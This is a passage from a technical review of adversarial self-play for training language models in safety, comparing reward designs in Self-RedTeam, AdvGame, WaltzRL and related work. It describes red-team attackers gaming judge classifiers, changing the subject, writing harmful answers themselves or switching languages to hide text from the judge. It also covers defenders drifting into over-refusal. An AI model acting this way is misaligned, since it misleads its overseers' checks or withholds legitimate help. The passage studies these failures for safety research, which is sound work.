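A judge can also reward attacks that haven't worked. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge detects all of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the replies to failed attacks as harmful. Out of 10,000 attacks, it would reward 100 that succeeded and 198 that failed, so about two thirds of the rewards would go to failed attacks.

The problem grows as the defender gets safer, even though the judge is no less accurate:

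| Attacks that truly succeed | Rewarded attacks that are false |
|---|---|
| 20% | 7% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

When a harmless reply is wrongly scored as a successful attack, complementary rewards penalize the defender as much as they would for a harmful reply. With GRPO, if that false success is the only success among eight attacks, its advantage is 2.65 for the attacker and −2.65 for the defender.

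If the errors were spread evenly, they would mostly add noise. An attack that truly works with probability P would earn an average of

P + 0.02(1 − P) = 0.02 + 0.98P

The constant 0.02 drops out of the average policy-gradient update, and attacks that work more often still earn more reward. Training would be slower but would still favour those attacks.

Real classifiers make more mistakes on some texts than on others, and an attacker can learn which. Suppose the attacker gets a reward of 1 whenever the classifier flags a reply as harmful. One tactic works 3% of the time, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies, so the average reward is about 0.04. A second tactic never works, but it produces replies full of alarming words, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of them. Its average reward is 0.10, so training favours the tactic that finds no weaknesses.

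When the judge wrongly flags safe replies, the defender can only avoid the kinds of reply that the judge tends to flag. A flat refusal is probably the easiest way to do that, so these errors could add to over-refusal.

Missing a harmful reply is a harder error to notice than flagging a harmless one. When the judge misses a harmful reply, the attacker gets no reward and the defender gets the full reward. The attacker is therefore not trained to try the same prompt again, and the defender learns to repeat the reply.

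Judge errors may also contribute to narrowing. Early in Tava's first three runs, the judge counted about 4% of attacks as successful. Tava had no human check of the judge's verdicts, so the judge's error rate is unknown. If it had wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, almost half of those early successes would have been false. By the end, when the judge counted 40% of attacks as successful, the same error rate would have made only 3% of successes false. The attacker's early habits would therefore have formed when its rewards were least reliable. Tava leaves open whether the favoured attacks exploited weaknesses in the defender or biases in the judge.

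### Keeping attacks faithful to the seed

An attacker can also earn reward by changing the task. With the reward values given earlier, the attacker in Self-RedTeam can earn up to 2 from a harmful prompt but no more than 0 from a harmless prompt that draws a harmless reply, so it has an incentive to turn harmless seeds into harmful requests. The defender would then see too few harmless prompts to learn when it should answer.

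Liu and colleagues discourage this with the faithfulness reward, which depends on whether the judge gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed, harmful or harmless.

The attacker can still change the subject, because its prompt only has to match the seed's label. If the seed asks for a program that deletes government files, a harmful request about disinformation counts as faithful. The attacker trained against a fixed defender did something like this, writing variants of a disinformation campaign for many different seeds. Its instructions included staying on topic, but the reward didn't depend on whether it did. The same classifier also labels the prompt and the reply, so a prompt that causes classification errors could earn both rewards by mistake.

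Bullwinkel and colleagues use a stricter check. Their judge gives each prompt three marks out of 10, for faithfulness to the goal (f), compliance with the assigned strategy (c) and coherence (h). The reward is

f · (c + h) / 200

A fluent prompt that has almost nothing to do with the goal might get f = 1 and c = h = 10, for a reward of 0.1. A slightly clumsy prompt that stays on topic might get f = 9 and c = h = 7, for a reward of 0.63. Because f multiplies the other marks, a well-written prompt still gets a low reward if it abandons the goal.

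Their score for the defender's reply has the same form, but with marks for how well the reply matches the goal's intent, how harmful it is and how detailed it is. A reply with full marks for intent and detail but none for harm still scores 10 · (0 + 10) / 200 = 0.5. The judge may prevent this in practice by giving harmless replies low marks for intent. If it doesn't, the attacker earns half of the maximum reward for a harmless answer, and the defender loses the same amount.

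Simple rules can catch some tricks that a language-model judge might miss. During multi-turn training, the attacker often wrote the harmful answer itself instead of trying to get it from the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues look for signs of this, such as code blocks and numbered lists, and cancel the reward for the prompt when they find them. This removes only part of the incentive, because the attacker can still earn the reward for the defender's reply. They also give the defender no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request are non-Latin, because switching languages could hide harmful text from the judge.

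GPT-Red's validity checks go further and deny the attacker any reward for an invalid attack. A system with complementary rewards must then decide what to give the defender. Reducing the defender's reward for its reply would penalize it over an attack that didn't count, but giving it full reward may reinforce a bad reply. Leaving the exchange out of training for both roles avoids both problems.

### Checking the judge

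Self-RedTeam's safety gains don't seem to depend on one judge. Liu and colleagues replaced WildGuard with Qwen3Guard during training, and the resulting defender did better on eight of nine measures of harmful requests and equally well on the ninth. For example, WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded 44.1% of the time against it, compared with 48.9% against the version trained with WildGuard. However, it answered slightly fewer harmless requests on both tests. The trained models also resisted adaptive attacks better when other judges scored the results.

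This is good evidence that the defenders became safer. It doesn't show how many of the attacker's rewards were genuine, because a defender can improve even if some of its training examples are wrong. To measure that, people could review a random sample of rewarded attacks from different stages of training. Reviewing a sample of unrewarded attacks would reveal harmful replies the judge missed.

A second judge could reduce errors during training. If two judges each wrongly flag 2% of harmless replies, and their mistakes are independent, they both flag the same harmless reply only 0.04% of the time. With a true success rate of 1%, requiring them to agree would cut the false share of rewards from 66% to about 4%. The benefit would be smaller in practice because judges often misjudge the same texts. Requiring agreement would also reject more genuine successes.

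The remedies for narrowing don't help here. Defenders with different weaknesses still share a judge, so an attack that fools the judge can earn a reward against all of them. A novelty bonus may make the problem worse, because it encourages the attacker to write unusual prompts, and a classifier is more likely to make mistakes on text unlike its training data.

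## Do rewards that are not zero-sum work better?

Under complementary rewards, the attacker is rewarded for anything that lowers the defender's score, even if it is unrelated to safety. Some researchers have therefore given the attacker a separate reward. Earlier work in image generation and maze design used similar ideas.

### Two precedents

In the minimax version of a generative adversarial network, the generator minimises log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a fake image is real. The discriminator computes D from a raw score ℓ as D = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ), so the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to ℓ is −D. If D = 0.01, the gradient that reaches the generator is scaled by 0.01, which is why the generator learns so slowly early in training. Goodfellow and colleagues instead proposed minimising −log D, whose slope of −(1 − D) scales the gradient by 0.99 for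 the same D.

In both versions, the generator is trained to raise D on its fakes and the discriminator is trained to lower it. Players whose rewards don't add up to a constant can therefore still have no shared goal.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained an adversary to design mazes for another model, the protagonist. If the adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's, its best maze is one with the goal walled off, which teaches the protagonist nothing. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second maze-solver, the antagonist, and rewards the adversary for regret:

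regret = antagonist's reward − protagonist's reward

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which each solver's reward is its chance of reaching the goal.

| Maze | Protagonist | Antagonist | Adversary's reward under minimax | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Winding corridor | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Walled-off goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimax adversary chooses the maze with the walled-off goal, while an adversary that maximises regret chooses the corridor, which the protagonist could learn to solve. Once the protagonist does as well there as the antagonist, the regret is 0 and the adversary has to look for another maze. Dennis and colleagues report that protagonists trained this way did better in unfamiliar mazes than those trained on random or minimax mazes.

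PAIRED keeps the two sides' aims opposed but changes what they compete over to regret, which the adversary and antagonist maximise and the protagonist minimises.

### What regret would do in a safety game

In safety training, the equivalent of a walled-off maze is a malicious prompt for which no reply scores higher than a refusal. The useless equilibrium that La Malfa and colleagues describe requires the attacker to send only such prompts.

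Rewarding the attacker for the defender's regret would remove that equilibrium. Let M(p) be the highest score that any reply to prompt p can get, and let R(p) be the defender's average score on p. The attacker's reward would be M(p) − R(p), and the defender's would be R(p) − M(p).

1. Regret is never negative, and a defender that always gives a best reply has zero regret on every prompt. The value of the game is therefore 0.
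2. At a Nash equilibrium, the attacker's average reward is 0 and it can't gain by sending a different prompt. Regret must therefore be 0 on every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.
3. Zero regret means that every reply the defender might give is a best one.

A defender that refuses every prompt fails this condition if even one prompt has a useful safe answer. The conclusion is as strong as the one Wen and colleagues get from a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but it needs only a Nash equilibrium, and the game is still zero-sum.

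However, nobody knows M(p). PAIRED estimates the best achievable reward from the antagonist's performance, so a safety version would need a second defender. The attacker would then earn nothing for finding a weakness that both defenders share, which is a serious drawback if both start from the same model.

### How AdvGame swaps the rewards

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the attacker and defender shouldn't have exactly opposed objectives. Their system, AdvGame, uses a separate model for each and scores replies on compliance (C), which means doing what the seed asked, and deflection (F), which means engaging with the user while steering towards safe, related information.

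| Seed | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | C | F |
| Harmless | F | C |

The attacker tries to make harmful requests look acceptable and harmless ones look dangerous. For both kinds of seed, the rewards add up to C + F, and this sum varies because a reply can do badly on both C and F.

The next table shows what this means for a harmful seed. The deflection scores follow the instructions Paulus and colleagues give their judge, which scores from 0 to 10. The compliance scores are invented.

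| Reply | Defender's reward (F) | Attacker's reward if zero-sum (10 − F) | Attacker's reward in AdvGame (C) | Sum in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full harmful instructions | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Overview that leaks a minor detail | 6 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Safe, informative redirection | 9 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Paulus and colleagues argue against zero-sum rewards mainly because the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish. Gibberish isn't a compliant answer, but it isn't a good deflection either, so the defender loses. Confusing the defender is also easier than getting it to help with a crime. They expect such a game not to reach its equilibrium and to produce a defender that isn't robust. With the rewards swapped, the attacker gets no reward for gibberish.

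The table also shows a drawback of swapping. Both players get a higher reward when the defender leaks a minor detail than when it flatly refuses, so both rewards can rise while safety falls. This is close to the collusion that complementary rewards rule out, although the defender's reward is still higher for a fully safe redirection than for the leak. A zero-sum attacker would have the opposite problem. It would get a higher reward for a refusal than for a small leak, because this judge gives refusals lower scores.

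How much gibberish matters depends on what the judge measures. In Safety Self-Play, the score reflects how well the reply serves the harmful goal, so gibberish should get the lowest score and earn the attacker nothing, even though the rewards are complementary. In Self-RedTeam, if the judge labels gibberish as harmless but not as a refusal, the attacker gets 0 for it on a harmful prompt, which is between the −2 for a refusal and the 2 for a harmful answer. Gibberish becomes a problem when the score that the attacker and defender compete over also measures the quality of the reply.

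### Comparing replies in pairs

AdvGame's judge looks at two outputs together and picks the better one. Paulus and colleagues chose this because language models are more reliable at comparing two replies than at giving one reply an absolute score. Each training step uses 32 seeds:

1. The attacker writes two prompts for each seed, and the judge checks that each keeps the seed's meaning.
2. The defender, which doesn't see the seed, writes two replies to each faithful prompt.
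3. The judge picks the better reply to each prompt by the defender's standard.
4. The judge compares those two winning replies by the attacker's standard. The prompt that led to the better one wins.
5. Both models learn from the winners and losers.

A prompt that changes the seed's meaning always loses to one that doesn't, and if neither is faithful, the system skips the seed.

The defender learns through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which turns each comparison into a loss:

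−log σ( β · [ log( π(y₁ | p) / π₀(y₁ | p) ) − log( π(y₂ | p) / π₀(y₂ | p) ) ] )

Here y₁ is the winning reply and y₂ the losing one, π₀ is the starting model, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and β is 0.1. The loss falls when the winner gains probability relative to the loser, with both measured against the starting model. If the winner's probability doubles and the loser's halves, the loss goes from 0.69 to 0.63. The attacker's loss has the same form, with prompts in place of replies.

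The judge picks a winner in each comparison, so the attacker can still learn which of two failed attacks came closer to succeeding. If neither came close, the judge's choice is mostly noise.

Smoothed copies of the two models generate the prompts and replies. Each copy's weights are a moving average of the trained model's weights. Paulus and colleagues call 0.95 the decay rate, which normally means each update keeps 95% of the old average. Their formula instead applies the 0.95 to the new model's weights, so the amount of smoothing is unclear.

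They also argue that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium even though it isn't zero-sum. For any prompt, the KL penalty gives the defender exactly one best distribution over replies, and the attacker then has exactly one best distribution over prompts. However, the defender's best distribution depends on whether the seed was harmful, and the defender sees only the prompt. When harmful and harmless seeds can lead to the same prompt, the defender's best distribution depends on how often the attacker uses that prompt for each kind of seed. The defender's problem then can't be solved separately from the attacker's, so the proof doesn't cover the game that the models actually play.

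### AdvGame's results

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama attacker started from a version of the model without safety training, because the standard model refused to write attacks. They also trained a version of AdvGame with GRPO and numerical scores, which is closer to Self-RedTeam. In the table, the first three tests for each model give attack success rates in percent, the next two give the share of harmless requests answered, and Arena-Hard measures general helpfulness.

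| Model | Test | Before training | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame, scores | AdvGame, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | HarmBench, disguised | 31.6 | 16.8 | 14.9 | 4.7 |
| | WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 22.3 | 8.5 |
| | DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| | WildJailbreak, harmless | 100.0 | 98.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 |
| | XSTest, harmless | 82.4 | 82.8 | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| | Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 51.5 | 61.3 |
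| Llama | HarmBench, disguised | 25.0 | 14.9 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| | WildJailbreak | 58.6 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 6.4 |
| | DAN | 49.3 | 32.3 | 0.3 | 42.0 |
| | WildJailbreak, harmless | 98.8 | 72.8 | 45.6 | 69.9 |
| | XSTest, harmless | 84.4 | 75.6 | 80.8 | 88.0 |
| | Arena-Hard | 33.6 | 13.6 | 20.7 | 41.0 |

The pairwise version is safer than Self-RedTeam on five of the six measures and much more helpful on Arena-Hard. The exception is Llama's result on DAN, where attacks succeeded 42% of the time. Two defences that work on a model's internal activations held the DAN success rate to 1% or less on a similar Llama model, though both answered fewer harmless requests.

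Swapping the rewards didn't prevent over-refusal. The Llama defender trained with scores resisted almost every attack but answered fewer than half of the harmless requests that resemble attacks. The pairwise version answered only 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to the Llama attacker, which they think was too weak to produce the full range of these requests.

The pairwise Qwen defender also held up against attacks that adapt to it. PAIR succeeded against it 7.2% of the time, compared with 37.2% against Self-RedTeam. GCG succeeded about equally often against both, at 25.3% and 23.4%. GCG produces unreadable strings, which AdvGame's attacker doesn't learn to write.

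The Qwen attacker is useful on its own. With ten prompts per goal, at least one worked against the original Qwen model for 55.6% of HarmBench's goals, compared with 45.0% for PAIR and 61.6% for GCG. If the ten attempts were independent and all goals equally hard, each prompt would succeed about 8% of the time. The attacker succeeded on 40.9% of goals against Self-RedTeam and 11.3% against its own defender. The paper gives no matching figure for the attacker before training, so we can't tell how much the game improved it.

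### Which part of AdvGame helped?

In an appendix, Paulus and colleagues say that swapping the rewards prevents training from degenerating into gibberish. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* makes nearly the opposite claim, that keeping the rewards complementary prevents degenerate solutions, but neither paper tests its claim.

The next table gives the attack success rates for versions of the Qwen system with one component changed.

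| Version | HarmBench, disguised | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pairwise system | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No moving averages | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

All four versions use separate models and swapped rewards. None gives the attacker the opposite of the defender's preferences while keeping the separate models and pairwise judge, so the paper's ablations don't isolate the effect of the reward structure.

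Comparing Self-RedTeam with the score-based AdvGame doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards either, because AdvGame also gives the attacker and defender separate weights, and the two systems use different judges.

The ablations show that other parts of the system matter a great deal. When the moving averages were removed but the rewards were still swapped, WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded 49.5% of the time, more often than against Self-RedTeam. *MAGIC*'s strong results also cast doubt on the idea that zero-sum rewards can't work with separate models.

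### Adding a reward that both sides share

Any pair of rewards, u for the attacker and v for the defender, splits into a part that the players contest and a part that they share:

- u = (u − v)/2 + (u + v)/2
- v = −(u − v)/2 + (u + v)/2

The part of the reward that both players share never changes in a constant-sum game, but in AdvGame it is half of C + F, which rewards both players for avoiding gibberish.

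Language Self-Play provides the cleanest test of adding a shared reward to a zero-sum game, though it trains instruction following rather than safety. Kuba and colleagues added a quality rating to both players' rewards, a score out of seven for things like whether the instruction is clear and the response is helpful. If V is the Solver's original average reward and Q is the average quality rating, the Challenger gets −V + Q and the Solver gets V + Q. The players still compete over V, but both benefit from a higher Q.

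The rating made almost no difference when training started from the original model. It seemed to help more when Kuba and colleagues started from a model already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. That model beat the original 40.9% of the time. Further self-play with the rating raised this to 43.1%, while strictly zero-sum self-play lowered it slightly to 40.0%. The benchmark has 805 instructions, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, and with only one run of each version, the difference could be due to chance. The version with the rating also got worse on some groups of instructions, including typical chatbot queries.

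Some of the Challenger's instructions resemble the walled-off mazes. After 1,000 iterations, one called for a working submarine that could reach 100 metres using a single scuba tank. After 1,500, another called for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. Kuba and colleagues don't say which version of the game produced these instructions.

Designers can also discourage impossible tasks by rewarding intermediate difficulty. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, trained one model both to insert bugs into working programs and to fix them. This isn't a safety game either. The fixer makes four attempts at each bug and gets 1 for a repair that passes the program's tests. The generator gets

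- 1 if the share of successful repairs falls within a chosen middle range;
- −α if all four attempts succeed or all four fail;
- −1 if the bug is invalid;
- 0 otherwise.

The game isn't zero-sum, because the generator does better when the fixer can solve some of its bugs. The generator's bugs still became harder but less realistic during training, and the fixer's performance on human-written bugs rose early and then fell. The tests can show that a program is broken, but not whether a person would plausibly have made that mistake.

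Choi and colleagues responded with two changes based on 900 reference bugs from people and language models. They gave the generator a bonus for writing similar bugs and mixed some of the reference bugs into the fixer's training. The average repair rate was 25.8% before training, 29.1% after ordinary self-play and 36.1% with both changes. Neither change alone raised it above 30.9%. Most of the gain was on bugs from language models. On human-written bugs, the rate rose only from 63.7% to 65.0%, or about two more of the 127 test problems.

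A safety attacker could drift in the same way, towards prompts that beat its current opponent but that no real user would send. Mixing known attacks into the defender's training would be equivalent to Choi and colleagues' reference bugs, and wouldn't require changing the rewards.

Rewarding a task-setter for hitting a target success rate has another weakness. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) points out that the task-setter may have a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the solver does. If the target is 50%, it can ask the solver to guess the result of a coin toss. The solver succeeds half the time however skilled it becomes, so the task-setter gets full reward and learning stops. The paper contrasts this with two-player zero-sum games, where exploring the rules fully is desirable. In such a game, the coin toss would earn the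 task-setter less than a harder question.

### A cooperative game with no attacker

In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced WaltzRL, which trains two models to cooperate on safety instead of competing. Both start as copies of Llama-3.1-8B. A conversation model answers the user, and a feedback model checks the answer and can suggest a revision. Both run when the system is in use. The attacks come from a fixed dataset, so neither model learns to attack.

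The conversation model's reward, R, is 1 if its reply is safe and doesn't refuse a harmless request, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model's main reward is the improvement it brings about:

R(revised reply) − R(first reply)

The model giving advice gets a reward of 1 if its advice turns an unsafe answer into a safe one, and −1 if its advice turns a good answer into a refusal. It receives this reward only if it has correctly labelled the first answer as unsafe, over-refusing or satisfactory. It also gets smaller rewards for using the right format and, early in training, for correct labels.

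Rewards can be hard to choose even when the models share a goal. Zhang and colleagues write the overall objective as the sum of both models' rewards, which, taken literally, favours a bad first reply followed by a successful correction. A good first reply earns the pair 1 plus the smaller rewards, while a bad one that the feedback model fixes earns 1 for the revision plus an extra reward for the improvement. Training avoids this problem because each model learns only from its own reward, so the conversation model gains nothing from a bad first reply.

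The table gives average rates in percent over three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| Conversation model trained alone | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| Two untrained models working together | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| WaltzRL | 3.7 | 7.6 |

WaltzRL beat a conversation model trained with the same reward but no partner, so cooperation helped. Part of the advantage comes from a second chance to answer. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded the feedback model for the quality of the revised reply instead of how much the reply improved, attack success rose to 8.4%, while refusals fell slightly to 6.7%. General abilities barely changed, and the feedback model intervened on only 6.7% of ordinary requests.

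These results don't show whether cooperation is better than a zero-sum game. The main comparisons don't include a system with a trained attacker, and WaltzRL doesn't train against an opponent that adapts. The two approaches could also be combined by training an attacker against the conversation and feedback models as a team.

### What the coupling is worth

The systems differ in what their players contest and what they share.

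| System | Purpose | Contested | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | Solving mazes | Regret | Nothing |
| Language Self-Play | Following instructions | Solver's original reward | Quality rating |
| Anchored Self-Play | Repairing code | Whether the fixer always succeeds | Bugs the fixer can sometimes repair |
| AdvGame | Safety | Whether the defender complies or deflects | Readable, relevant replies |
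| WaltzRL | Safety, with no attacker | Nothing | Safe replies without over-refusal |

Rewards that are not zero-sum have a theoretical drawback. The game may no longer have a single value, and the players' average strategies may no longer approach a Nash equilibrium.

A weaker form of the safety guarantee can still hold. A bonus of up to b for the attacker lowers the floor on the safety score v in Liu and colleagues' theorem from 0 to −b. A quality bonus of up to b for the defender has the same effect if the attacker's reward remains −v. The defender can always earn a total of at least 0 by refusing, so its average v at equilibrium is at least −b. This bound applies to every prompt, because the attacker would exploit any prompt on which the average was lower.

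A small bonus for useful answers therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly, and the attacker gets no extra reward for making replies worse in ways that don't affect v. This seems a better compromise than combining safety and quality into one score and making all of it zero-sum.

Giving the attacker a reward it shares with the defender is harder to justify unless it prevents a specific failure. Gibberish is one such failure, but a developer could deal with it by making only the harm part of the reward zero-sum. Wallace and colleagues had a different reason for using asymmetric rewards in GPT-Red, which also require the defender to finish its original task.

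Paulus and colleagues' system, AdvGame, would be a good place to test these options. Researchers could train three versions of it, each with separate models, pairwise judging and moving averages. In the first, the attacker would prefer whatever the defender disprefers. In the second, it would prefer more compliant or more deflecting replies, as it does now. In the third, it would prefer more harmful replies. If Paulus and colleagues are right, the first version should produce far more gibberish. If it doesn't, and its defender is just as safe, the swapped rewards probably weren't responsible for AdvGame's results.
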